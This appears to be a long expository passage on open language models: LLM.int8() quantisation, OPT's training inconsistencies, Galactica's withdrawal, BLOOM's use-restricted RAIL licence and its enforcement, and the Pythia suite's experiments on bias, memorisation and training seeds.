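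stored value = round(127 × x / largest |x| in the block)

If the largest number is 3, neighbouring stored values are 0.024 apart. If it is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and every number between about −0.24 and 0.24 rounds to zero. A single very large number can therefore destroy most of the information in the block.

Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in the activations of large models, some of them 20 times larger than the other values. They examined GPT-2, GPT-J and five earlier Meta models of up to 13 billion parameters, but did not count outliers in OPT. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outliers in a text of 2,048 tokens. They occurred in only 6 features, which are fixed places in the list of numbers the model computes for each token. Setting the outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random features raised it by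 0.1%.

Their method picks out every feature that contains a value of 6 or more and leaves it in 16 bits. It converts the remaining 99.9% of values to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights. The table gives perplexity on web text for three of the earlier Meta models (lower is better):

| Method | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
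| Full precision (32 bits) | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one scale | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, scales by row and column | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With either of the simpler 8-bit methods, the largest of the three models does worse than the smallest.

To test whether the method still worked at larger sizes, the team measured the accuracy of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on four standard tasks. LLM.int8() matched the 16-bit models throughout, while the accuracy of the version without special treatment for outliers fell to that of random guessing. A university server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards, with 192 gigabytes of memory in total, could now run OPT-175B. Previously, the largest OPT model it could hold had 66 billion parameters.

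Dettmers and colleagues found that the outliers spread gradually across layers when they arranged the models by perplexity. When they arranged them by size, the spread seemed sudden, from 65% of layers at 6 billion parameters to all of them at 6.7 billion. But the smaller model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the larger was Meta's, so they also differed in data and training. Xia and colleagues had already found that perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than size did, and Dettmers and colleagues saw the same pattern across models from three developers.

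Dettmers and colleagues also suspected that outliers make 16-bit training unstable in models above 6.7 billion parameters, because multiplying outliers can easily produce numbers too large for the format. That explanation would fit the growing activations that Meta's engineers saw before OPT's loss diverged, but neither team tested the connection.

### Limits as a testbed

Meta presented the smaller OPT models as a way to study the effect of size alone. All nine trained on 300 billion tokens, but other settings changed along with size. The table gives the number of tokens per training step, the number of steps this implies, and the highest planned learning rate:

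| Parameters | Tokens per step | Steps (approx.) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 350 million | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 0.0006, 0.0003 |
| 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion | 1 million | 300,000 | 0.0002, 0.00016 |
| 6.7 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00012 |
| 13 billion, 30 billion | 4 million | 75,000 | 0.0001 |
| 66 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00008 |
| 175 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00012 |

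The learning rates in the last column mostly fall as the models get larger, which is a common choice. But OPT-175B had a higher peak rate than OPT-66B, and its engineers then changed the rate by hand during training. Zhang and colleagues report that these changes clearly affected perplexity. Researchers therefore can't be sure that a difference in ability between these two models comes from size. Comparisons among the smaller models are safer, though a difference between the 6.7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models could still come from the halved number of training steps.

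All the OPT models were trained on the same amount of data, so OPT-175B had fewer than two tokens per parameter and the smallest model had 2,400. After the run had ended, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that most large models had been trained on too little text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably applied to theirs. Cerebras later compared OPT's scores with those of models that had a better balance of size and training data.

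Meta did not publish the assembled training data. The sources were mostly public, and included RoBERTa's training data, parts of the Pile and a collection of Reddit comments. Meta's team removed near-duplicates across the sources and kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit discussion, which cut the Reddit data by about two thirds. They also left out parts of the Pile that had made a 1.3-billion-parameter model unstable. As with GPT-2, outsiders could build a similar dataset but could not be certain whether the model had seen a given passage, or how often. They also could not check directly whether the Reddit data had caused the model's stereotypes.

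Meta also made few checkpoints public, and Xia and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, had to get theirs from OPT's developers. Researchers still use OPT's design to study training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows a model with this design from step 100 to step 30,800, testing at each checkpoint whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. From 2023, Pythia was a better choice for researchers who wanted to compare training across many model sizes. Its developers compared it with OPT and other suites.

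### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, another family of models, trained on scientific text. The models came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (Meta AI, *Galactica 120B*, 2022). The paper *Galactica* (2022) reports that the largest solved 20.4% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Anyone could try Galactica on a public website, and Meta promoted it as able to summarise papers, write encyclopaedia articles and annotate proteins (Computing, *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*).

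Users soon showed that Galactica also produced false and biased text in the style of scientific writing. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) calls the output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Galactica had scored well on equations and test questions, but those tests did not measure whether it would write an accurate encyclopaedia article. OPT-175B could also produce false statements, as Zhang and colleagues had warned in their paper, but Meta had offered it to researchers as something to study, whereas it offered Galactica to the public as a tool for scientists.

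Meta took the website down within three days. The Galactica team announced on 17 November that it had paused the demo and that the models remained available to researchers. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes this announcement and takes it to mean that researchers had to ask for the models. Snoswell and Burgess reported at the end of the month that anyone could still use the model's code. The weights stayed on Hugging Face, where the page for the largest model was still up in July 2026.

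Meta took down the Galactica website, where it could control access, but left the model's weights online, where it could not control their use. This dealt with part of the problem, since a student or journalist who might have believed a false summary was far more likely to use a website than to download a model with 120 billion parameters. Someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could still use the weights. Meta had required applications for OPT-175B six months earlier, yet it left Galactica, which was nearly twice the size of OPT-66B, available to download even after the public had seen how convincing its errors could be.

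## BLOOM and its licence with forbidden uses

In July 2022 BigScience, a research workshop with more than a thousand participants, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, almost the same size as Meta's OPT-175B. Meta had chosen who could have OPT-175B's weights. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but used the licence to restrict what they could do with it.

### The workshop

BigScience began in May 2021 and ran for about a year. Hugging Face and French researchers in language technology had won a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer, and soon opened the project to others. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and that hundreds contributed directly. They included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and worked in 30 groups under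 a shared ethical charter.

The participants wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 but less centred on English. They trained BLOOM on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and also published smaller models, the smallest with 560 million parameters.

### How the participants assembled ROOTS

BLOOM's training dataset, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 smaller datasets. Participants chose the sources for 62% of ROOTS, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023). Local groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, helped run events where people listed sources in their own languages, producing a catalogue of 252 sources. Participants also proposed websites, and the team took those sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive.

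The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. Without it, the team would have had about a third less text than it needed for its computing budget, and BLOOM would have been harder to compare with earlier models, which relied heavily on web pages. Native speakers set the limits for filters that removed spam, pornography and garbled pages. The filters discarded 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones. The team also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in the OSCAR text.

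English makes up 30% of ROOTS, followed by Simplified Chinese (16%), French (13%), Spanish (11%), Portuguese (5%) and Arabic (5%). The African languages other than Arabic total 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 1,322 gigabytes for the languages of Europe and Asia. The participants' choices therefore did much more to widen the range of languages than to even out the amount of text in each.

Separate groups worked on data governance, data collection, privacy and the law in different countries. BigScience released a large part of ROOTS, but only to people who committed to its ethical charter, and planned to decide on the rest according to the licence and needs of each source. This was more cautious than EleutherAI's release of the Pile, which anyone could download until rights holders objected to Books3. As a result, outsiders cannot freely download everything BLOOM was trained on.

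Despite this process, a bug led the team to keep only GitHub code under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a modified version of GPL software must do so under the same licence, a condition known as copyleft. BigScience put a similar condition in BLOOM's own licence.

### What the licence requires

The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes "responsible AI licences", helped BigScience write the terms. BigScience (2022) started from the Apache 2.0 licence and added restrictions on use. Anyone may download BLOOM, change it, share it and build commercial products on it, free of charge. In return, they agree not to use it for any of 13 purposes, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces in full. A user may not, for example:

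- break any applicable law
- spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- publish text without clearly stating that a machine generated it
- impersonate someone
- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights
- produce information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum cases, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud

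Anyone who passes BLOOM on must include these restrictions in their agreement with the recipient and provide a copy of the licence. This also applies to people who offer the model as an online service, and to derived models. The licence's broad definition of a derived model includes any new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot. The company can charge for the chatbot and write most of its own terms, but its customers must accept the model's original restrictions on use. If a customer builds another model from the chatbot, the restrictions apply to that model too.

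The first item on the list adds little, since people who break the law already risk punishment. The licence matters more where it forbids something legal, but there it can also block useful work. A user called murawaki raised this problem in yjernite's Hugging Face discussion, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. Murawaki studies ways to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship. The method fails if the text is labelled as machine-written.

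BigScience promised to discuss the objection. People can also ask the licensor for an exception, which helps a researcher with one project but is less practical for a whole field. A later version of the licence, for the image generator Stable Diffusion, dropped the labelling rule and the ban on impersonation.

### What would happen after a breach

If a clinic downloaded BLOOM and used it to answer patients' medical questions, BigScience would have to find out before it could enforce the licence. The clinic runs the model on its own computers, so BigScience has no record of its queries, and no one can reliably tell from the text which model wrote it.

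If BigScience did find out, the RAIL Initiative would advise it to contact the clinic and try to reach an agreement. If the clinic had uploaded its own version of the model without the required restrictions, BigScience could ask the hosting site to remove it. The last resort would be to go to court.

The licence also lets BigScience restrict the model remotely when someone breaks the terms, but this has little practical effect because BigScience cannot reach downloaded copies. The same paragraph of the licence asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. BigScience meant this for models found to have serious faults, but some developers feared they would have to pay for every update, even to a worse model. Yannic Kilcher, who had made GPT-4chan, proposed a version of the licence without this requirement.

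GPT-4chan is a useful test of use restrictions, although Kilcher built it from GPT-J, whose licence forbade no uses. If he had used BLOOM, posting on 4chan without stating that a machine had written the messages would have broken the licence. Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan anyway, so a use restriction would only have given the company another reason to act.

A lawsuit to enforce BLOOM's use restrictions would have an uncertain outcome. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examined such restrictions under American law and found that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. Developers had suspended some accounts, which would not stop anyone from using a downloaded model, but had otherwise let frequent violations pass.

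Henderson and Lemley see two main legal problems. Open source software licences rest on copyright, so someone who ignores the conditions loses permission to copy the program. But copyright probably does not protect a model's weights, which are numbers that a training program has calculated. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If the clinic passed BLOOM to a second clinic without the required terms, BigScience might have a claim against the first clinic but would struggle to bring one against the second.

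Under a doctrine called pre-emption, American courts may also reject contract claims that would recreate rights copyright law denies. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive pre-emption than bans on building competing models, because they protect the public and do not simply control copying.

Another difficulty is that BLOOM's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor. They were a loose group of people from dozens of countries, and it is unclear who among them would pay for a lawsuit. The licence makes permission to use the model irrevocable, subject to its conditions, and mentions termination only for people who sue over patents, so a court would have to decide whether a forbidden use ended the permission.

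RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which announces a general version of the licence for other models, leaves enforcement to each licensor. It argues that the restrictions still deter misuse because enforcement is always possible. This is plausible for large companies, whose lawyers check licences before anyone builds a product, but much less so for an anonymous spammer. The licence is therefore likely to have the most effect on people who were already fairly careful.

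Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws that forbid harmful uses directly, which would apply to anyone who misused a model, whether or not they had agreed to a licence. But legislation takes time, and a developer who wants to publish a model now can only choose among the available licences. It would be a mistake to count the licence as a strong safeguard when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

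### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, does not accept licences that restrict what people use a program for. The RAIL Initiative agrees that its licences "ARE NOT OPEN SOURCE LICENSES". It still calls them open because people can freely obtain, change, share and sell the models as long as they avoid the forbidden uses.

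In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) summarises its requirements. People must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. The developer must also publish the weights and code, and the training data where possible. BLOOM does not meet the definition because its licence forbids some uses, although its developers disclosed far more about its data than most. Many models under Apache 2.0 or similar licences also fall short, because their developers withhold the training data or code.

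Defenders of use restrictions think an ordinary open source licence sends the wrong message, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute deliberately exaggerates as "Do whatever you want with it". A developer who worries about misuse can at least state which uses are unacceptable.

The argument over whether to call these licences open source is mostly settled, since both sides agree that they are not. The practical objections are stronger. Someone who improves BLOOM cannot publish the result under an open source licence, because the restrictions have to stay. Models are also harder to combine when their licences forbid different uses, and every user has to work out what phrases such as "medical advice" cover. These burdens fall on everyone who follows BLOOM's licence, and its benefit depends on enforcement that nobody has shown to work.

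### How common such licences are

McDuff and colleagues analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions covered 12.1%, and ordinary open source licences covered 61.5%. If these percentages refer to the models with a licence, roughly 79,000 models had use restrictions. The restricted group includes Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families.

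McDuff and colleagues support these licences, and two of them helped develop the idea. They say adoption continues to grow, but they also cite their earlier study, in which the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The two studies may have counted differently, so the lower figure in the later study does not prove a decline, but it gives no sign that the share is still rising. The count also gives an unused model the same weight as one with millions of downloads.

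Some developers have switched between licences with and without use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits. Stable Diffusion's developers moved from a restricted licence to an open source one and back. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that courts have not tested the clauses and that good tools for detecting violations do not exist. They want researchers to build such tools, for example by marking a model's output so that people can trace it.

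### What researchers learned from BLOOM

BigScience published unusually detailed figures on the energy its model used. The final training run took about 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. The emissions follow from a simple calculation:

emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and the grid that supplied Jean Zay emitted about 0.057 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the run emitted about 25 tonnes. All the project's computing, including training trial models and testing the results, emitted about 67 tonnes. Published estimates of 50 to 80 tonnes for the model also count sources such as hardware manufacture and idle power use.

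*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of models, gives comparable figures for BLOOM and OPT. They include an allowance for cooling and other overheads. The table adds the electricity use that these figures imply, and what each run would have emitted at the average American rate of 0.385 kilograms per kilowatt-hour:

| Model | Electricity (MWh) | Local grid (kg per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | At the US average (tonnes) |
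|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 474 | 0.057 | 27 | 182 |
| OPT-175B | 355 | 0.231 | 82 | 137 |

Training BLOOM used about a third more electricity than training OPT but emitted only a third as much carbon dioxide. An outsider who does not know where a model was trained can therefore badly misestimate its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used a general method that put BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, roughly three to four times the published figures, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

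BigScience's members also built a search engine for ROOTS. If BLOOM produces a suspicious passage, a researcher can search the training text for the same or similar words and read short extracts. This partly makes up for the restricted access to the dataset.

BLOOM also gave researchers a large public model for studying how languages interact. BigScience's researchers fine-tuned it on English tasks with English instructions, and it also became better at following instructions in other languages it had originally been trained on. Developers may therefore not need to write examples of every task in every language.

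Training on many languages could still make a model worse at each one, since they all share the same parameters. Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, compared BLOOM with other model families on English tests and found this penalty small and inconsistent. BLOOM did worse on some tests, including LAMBADA, but about as well on others. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of multilingual training, because the families also differ in their data and training methods. Isolating it would require a second BLOOM trained the same way on English alone.

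## Pythia, a suite built for experiments

EleutherAI released its first models mainly to give people access to them. It built its next family, Pythia, for research, and released it in April 2023. Biderman and colleagues cared more about making the models comparable than about how well they performed. They trained every size on the same text in the same order, and published the text, the order and 154 checkpoints of each model.

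### What the older families lacked

Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a suite that scientists could use in controlled experiments:

- **Public access.** Anyone can get the models, and their training data is public too.
- **Training provenance.** The developers document the training and publish checkpoints. All sizes train on the data in one order, and a researcher can find out exactly which text a checkpoint has seen.
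- **Consistency across scale.** The models share a design that follows common practice, and their sizes span several factors of ten.

They checked six popular model families, including Google's T5, against these requirements, and none met all three. The table gives the number of checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each family. A count of one means only the final weights are available.

| Family | Parameters | Checkpoints | Main obstacle |
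|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 1 | No public training data |
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion (estimated) | 1 | Paid API only, with limits on research |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | 125 million to 20 billion | 30 | Different software, tokenisers and data order |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | 2 | No public training data |
| T5 | 60 million to 11 billion | 1 | Final weights only |
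| BLOOM | 560 million to 176 billion | 8 | Data on application; small differences in data order |

EleutherAI's earlier models had the most checkpoints, and researchers often used them as if they were a consistent suite. Carlini and colleagues did so when they measured how memorisation grows with model size, although they said repeatedly that they had no suitable suite for the work.

BLOOM models of different sizes saw their training data in a fairly consistent order. But when the loss diverged during training, the developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the passages involved. They did this separately for each size, so the models trained on slightly different data, and the developers did not document the skips.

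### The design

Pythia comes in eight sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates, which makes 16 models. Every run had 143,000 steps and used 299,892,736,000 tokens, about as many as for GPT-3 and OPT.

Because the order of the training text is fixed, the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models have been trained on exactly the same text by step 50,000. Any difference in what they can do at that step therefore can't be due to the text.

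The developers saved each model's random weights before training began, then saved checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then after every 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start. The developers also published the tokenised data and the software that rebuilds each batch, so anyone can look up the text a model trained on at any step.

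These tools are useful even to someone who already has the Pile, because the models trained on it never reached about a tenth of its 334 billion tokens (counted with Pythia's tokeniser). Counting how often a name occurs in the whole Pile would therefore give the wrong number for how often those models saw it. The copy without near-duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, and the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. Their second pass starts at around step 99,000, so researchers can study the effect of repetition by comparing checkpoints from just before and after. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that repetition lowered test scores. They also found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, which matches what Black and colleagues found when they trained GPT-NeoX-20B.

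### Comparability before performance

Every Pythia model, whatever its size, was trained in batches of about 2 million tokens per step. Developers usually choose the settings that suit each model size best, as OPT's engineers did when they varied the batch size. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, 2 million tokens is four to eight times the usual amount. The small Pythia models did not train badly with such large batches, although earlier work had suggested they would. The larger batches also let the team spread each small model's training over more processors and finish sooner.

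They made a similar choice about the models' internal design. In each layer of a Pythia model, the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron run at the same time, which is faster than the standard design of running the attention heads first. Developers had begun to do this in their largest models, but thought it made models with fewer than 6 billion parameters worse. Biderman and colleagues did it at every size and expected to lose some performance, but the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

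The team retrained all 16 models because the first version of the suite was inconsistent. Three of the sizes had trained with 4 million tokens per step, unlike the rest, and the two largest models had ended training with a learning rate of zero, while the others had ended at a tenth of their peak. Neither difference seemed likely to affect the findings, but the team also reran every analysis. It kept the old models online so that others could repeat earlier work. Training one model of each size took 136,070 processor-hours, so training two copies of the suite, twice each, took 544,280.

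The models still differ in more than size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million one (16 rather than 24), but they are wider. The models' names can also mislead, because they are based on parameter counts that include the lookup tables for tokens. Only 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters are outside those tables. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by name, but about 600 times its size if the tables are excluded, as Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

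### Changing the pronouns late in training

In the first of the paper's three case studies, Biderman and colleagues tested how far a model's gender bias depends on its training text. They changed one feature of the text and kept everything else the same. Comparing models trained on different datasets would not have answered the question, because datasets differ in many ways.

The Pythia researchers took models of four sizes with 21 billion tokens (7%) of training left and repeated the rest of the training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did a longer run covering the last 63 billion tokens (21%). They compared the retrained models with the published ones, which had finished training on the unchanged text.

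One of the two bias tests, WinoBias, uses sentences about people in different occupations. In one, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 counts as no bias. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it.

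The altered text lowered the WinoBias score at each size shown, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the long-passage test, hardly changed.

A WinoBias score near 0.5 can be misleading, though. If half of the occupations in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" would score exactly 0.5, even if it associated women with librarians as strongly as before. A model trained for 21 billion tokens on text with almost no masculine pronouns might answer this way. This would not explain the largest model's score, which fell below 0.5, but it may explain part of the drop in the others. The experiment does show that changing a small, late part of the training text can shift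 these measures.

For this experiment, the team needed the data order, a checkpoint from late in training, and the training program's internal state at that checkpoint, which includes running averages of recent adjustments to the weights. Without that state, the resumed run would have differed from the original for reasons unrelated to pronouns.

### Whether position affects memorisation

Several of Pythia's developers expected a model to memorise more of the text it saw late in training, because it would have less time to absorb that text into general knowledge. If so, placing private information early in the training data could help protect it.

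To test this, they went through the training data in order and gave the finished 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. If the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly, they classed the sequence as memorised. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512.

If position does not matter, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant average rate and independently of each other, like calls to a telephone exchange on a steady day. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution:

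P(k memorised sequences in a batch) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of memorised sequences per batch. With a λ of 2, for example, about 14% of batches would contain no memorised sequence, 27% would contain one and 27% two, both at the beginning and at the end of training. If the model memorised late text more often, more batches than expected would have very low or very high counts.

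The Poisson distribution fitted extremely well, both with and without near-duplicates. The developers' expectation was wrong, and moving a private passage to the start or end of the data will not stop a model from memorising it. A slight drift in the memorisation rate would widen the spread of counts only a little, so the test is better at ruling out a large effect of position than a small one.

This result depended on the published data order, which showed which sequences came early in training and which came late. The team used only the final weights, so it did not need the checkpoints.

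### When common numbers become easier

Earlier studies had shown that language models do better on questions about things that appear often in their training text. Those studies examined finished models, so they did not show when during training this pattern develops.

Biderman and colleagues gave the models multiplication questions of the form "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. Each prompt contained four worked examples. For each first number, they averaged the accuracy over all the second numbers. They then counted how often the first number had occurred in the text the model had seen so far. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of first numbers and the least common tenth.

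| Training step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The Pythia paper describes a "phase change" after step 65,000, in which models with 2.8 billion parameters or more start to show a link between frequency and accuracy. The table supports the difference between small and large models but not a sudden start, because the gap for the 12-billion-parameter model was already 47 points at step 65,000 and had been growing since the first measurement.

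One simple reason the small models showed no large gap is that they got few questions right even when the numbers were common, which left little room for accuracy to fall on rare ones. Even the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed a large gap only when given worked examples. Without them, its gap at the end of training was 4 points, compared with 42 for the largest model.

Frequency may not be the whole cause either, because common numbers such as 2, 10 and 50 are also easier to multiply by. This objection is weaker for the team's other test, which used trivia questions and counted how often the people and things in each question appeared together with the answer. Accuracy on that test also rose with frequency mainly in the larger models.

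The team could follow the effect through training because they had both checkpoints and the data order.

### Predicting what a large model will memorise

Scaling laws let developers estimate a large model's loss from small models. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether developers can also predict which passages a large model will memorise. They imagined an engineer whose data contains some text the model must not memorise, such as medical records, and who wants a warning before paying for the full training run.

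The team tried two kinds of predictor for which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise: smaller models, and the large model itself partway through training. They used the same memorisation test as before, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, and measured each predictor's precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages memorised by the predictor that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the predictor had also memorised. The second column of the table gives the computation each predictor needs as a share of the full run, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

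| Predictor | Computation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.2% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 11% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12 billion, stopped early | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 22% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 57% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, stopped later | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12 billion, near the end | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

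Precision is high throughout, so the large model will almost certainly memorise any passage that a small model memorises. Recall matters more to the engineer, and it is poor. If the large model will eventually memorise 1,000 of the medical records, a test on the 70-million-parameter model will find about 197 of them, and a test on the 1.4-billion-parameter model about 554. Biderman and colleagues advise against relying on small models to predict what a large one will memorise.

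The results also weaken the original Pythia paper's proposal to put sensitive text at the start of the training data. Pythia's developers had found that position did not affect memorisation, and suggested this order so that a developer could notice memorisation early and stop training. But after 16% of training, the model had memorised only half of the early passages it would have memorised by the end. The smaller models did somewhat better for the same computation, but the comparison is rough because the figures for partly trained models cover only the first 23 million sequences.

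The team considered other suites for this work but chose Pythia for its data order and checkpoints. Cerebras-GPT, which came out at almost the same time and also used the Pile, had no checkpoints from partway through training.

### Repeating the runs

Pythia has one training run per model size for each version of the data. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting weights and the order of its data, so the same recipe with another seed gives a different model. Pythia's developers estimated that training with 25 seeds for each size would cost about $10 million, and decided to train one good copy of each model instead.

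*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap by repeating the training with nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had added the two smallest sizes after the original paper. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints, which the team published along with the reshuffled data for each seed.

Average performance was largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and larger models consistently beat smaller ones on the tests where any of them did better than chance. The models also learned in similar stages. They started giving non-random answers at around step 1,000, and the information about grammar and meaning in their activations had mostly stopped changing by step 10,000.

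Individual answers were much less stable. To compare them, the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, models that differed only in their seed ended with a κ of about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to about 63% of them. So the 410-million-parameter model's approximate score should hold for other seeds, but whether it gets a certain question right may well depend on the seed.

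In two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, the loss jumped suddenly during training and the finished models did worse than the other eight of that size. The statistics of their weights departed from the normal pattern long before their test scores fell. But these statistics were little use as an early warning, since the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores reliably.

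Two in ten runs failed at the largest size tested, which is a reason for some caution about the bigger Pythia models. These still have only one run for each dataset because Van der Wal and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat them. The case studies of memorisation and of common numbers relied on models with billions of parameters, so nobody yet knows how much their results would change with another seed.

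The pronoun experiment partly avoids this problem, because each altered model and its comparison share weights up to the point where the text changes. Its bias tests are weaker, because scores on gender bias measures varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation mostly to small or poorly written tests, not to real differences between the models.

They also collect other researchers' findings on Pythia's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. Tigges and colleagues found that several kinds of attention head appear in Pythia models after roughly 2 to 10 billion training tokens, whatever the model's size. These include name mover heads, which Wang and colleagues first described as part of a circuit in GPT-2 small. This is some evidence that other models contain the same kinds of parts as that circuit, even if the exact set of heads differs.

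### Where Pythia falls short

The largest Pythia model has about a fifteenth as many parameters as OPT-175B or BLOOM, and many abilities that interest researchers are weak or missing in it. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, it scores 22%, barely above the smallest model's 21%. Because none of the Pythia models can solve such problems, researchers cannot use them to study how models learn to do so.

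The training text dates from 2020 or earlier and is mostly English. Biderman and colleagues wanted a dataset whose contents they knew well, and felt unable to judge the quality of text in dozens of languages. Models of all sizes trained on the same number of tokens, which keeps them comparable but puts the small ones far from the compute-optimal balance between model size and training data.

Pythia consists of base models, with no training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Researchers who want to study how a chatbot's manners or safeguards form during such training have to do it themselves or use another model. Newcomers may also have difficulty getting the full Pile.

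### Newer models with full documentation

Several later developers have published as much about their models as EleutherAI did, or more. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the OLMo models of 2024 and 2025 among earlier fully open releases. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers published checkpoints from every major training stage, including two that Pythia lacks, instruction training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They also published the code, the settings and the proportions in which they mixed their data.

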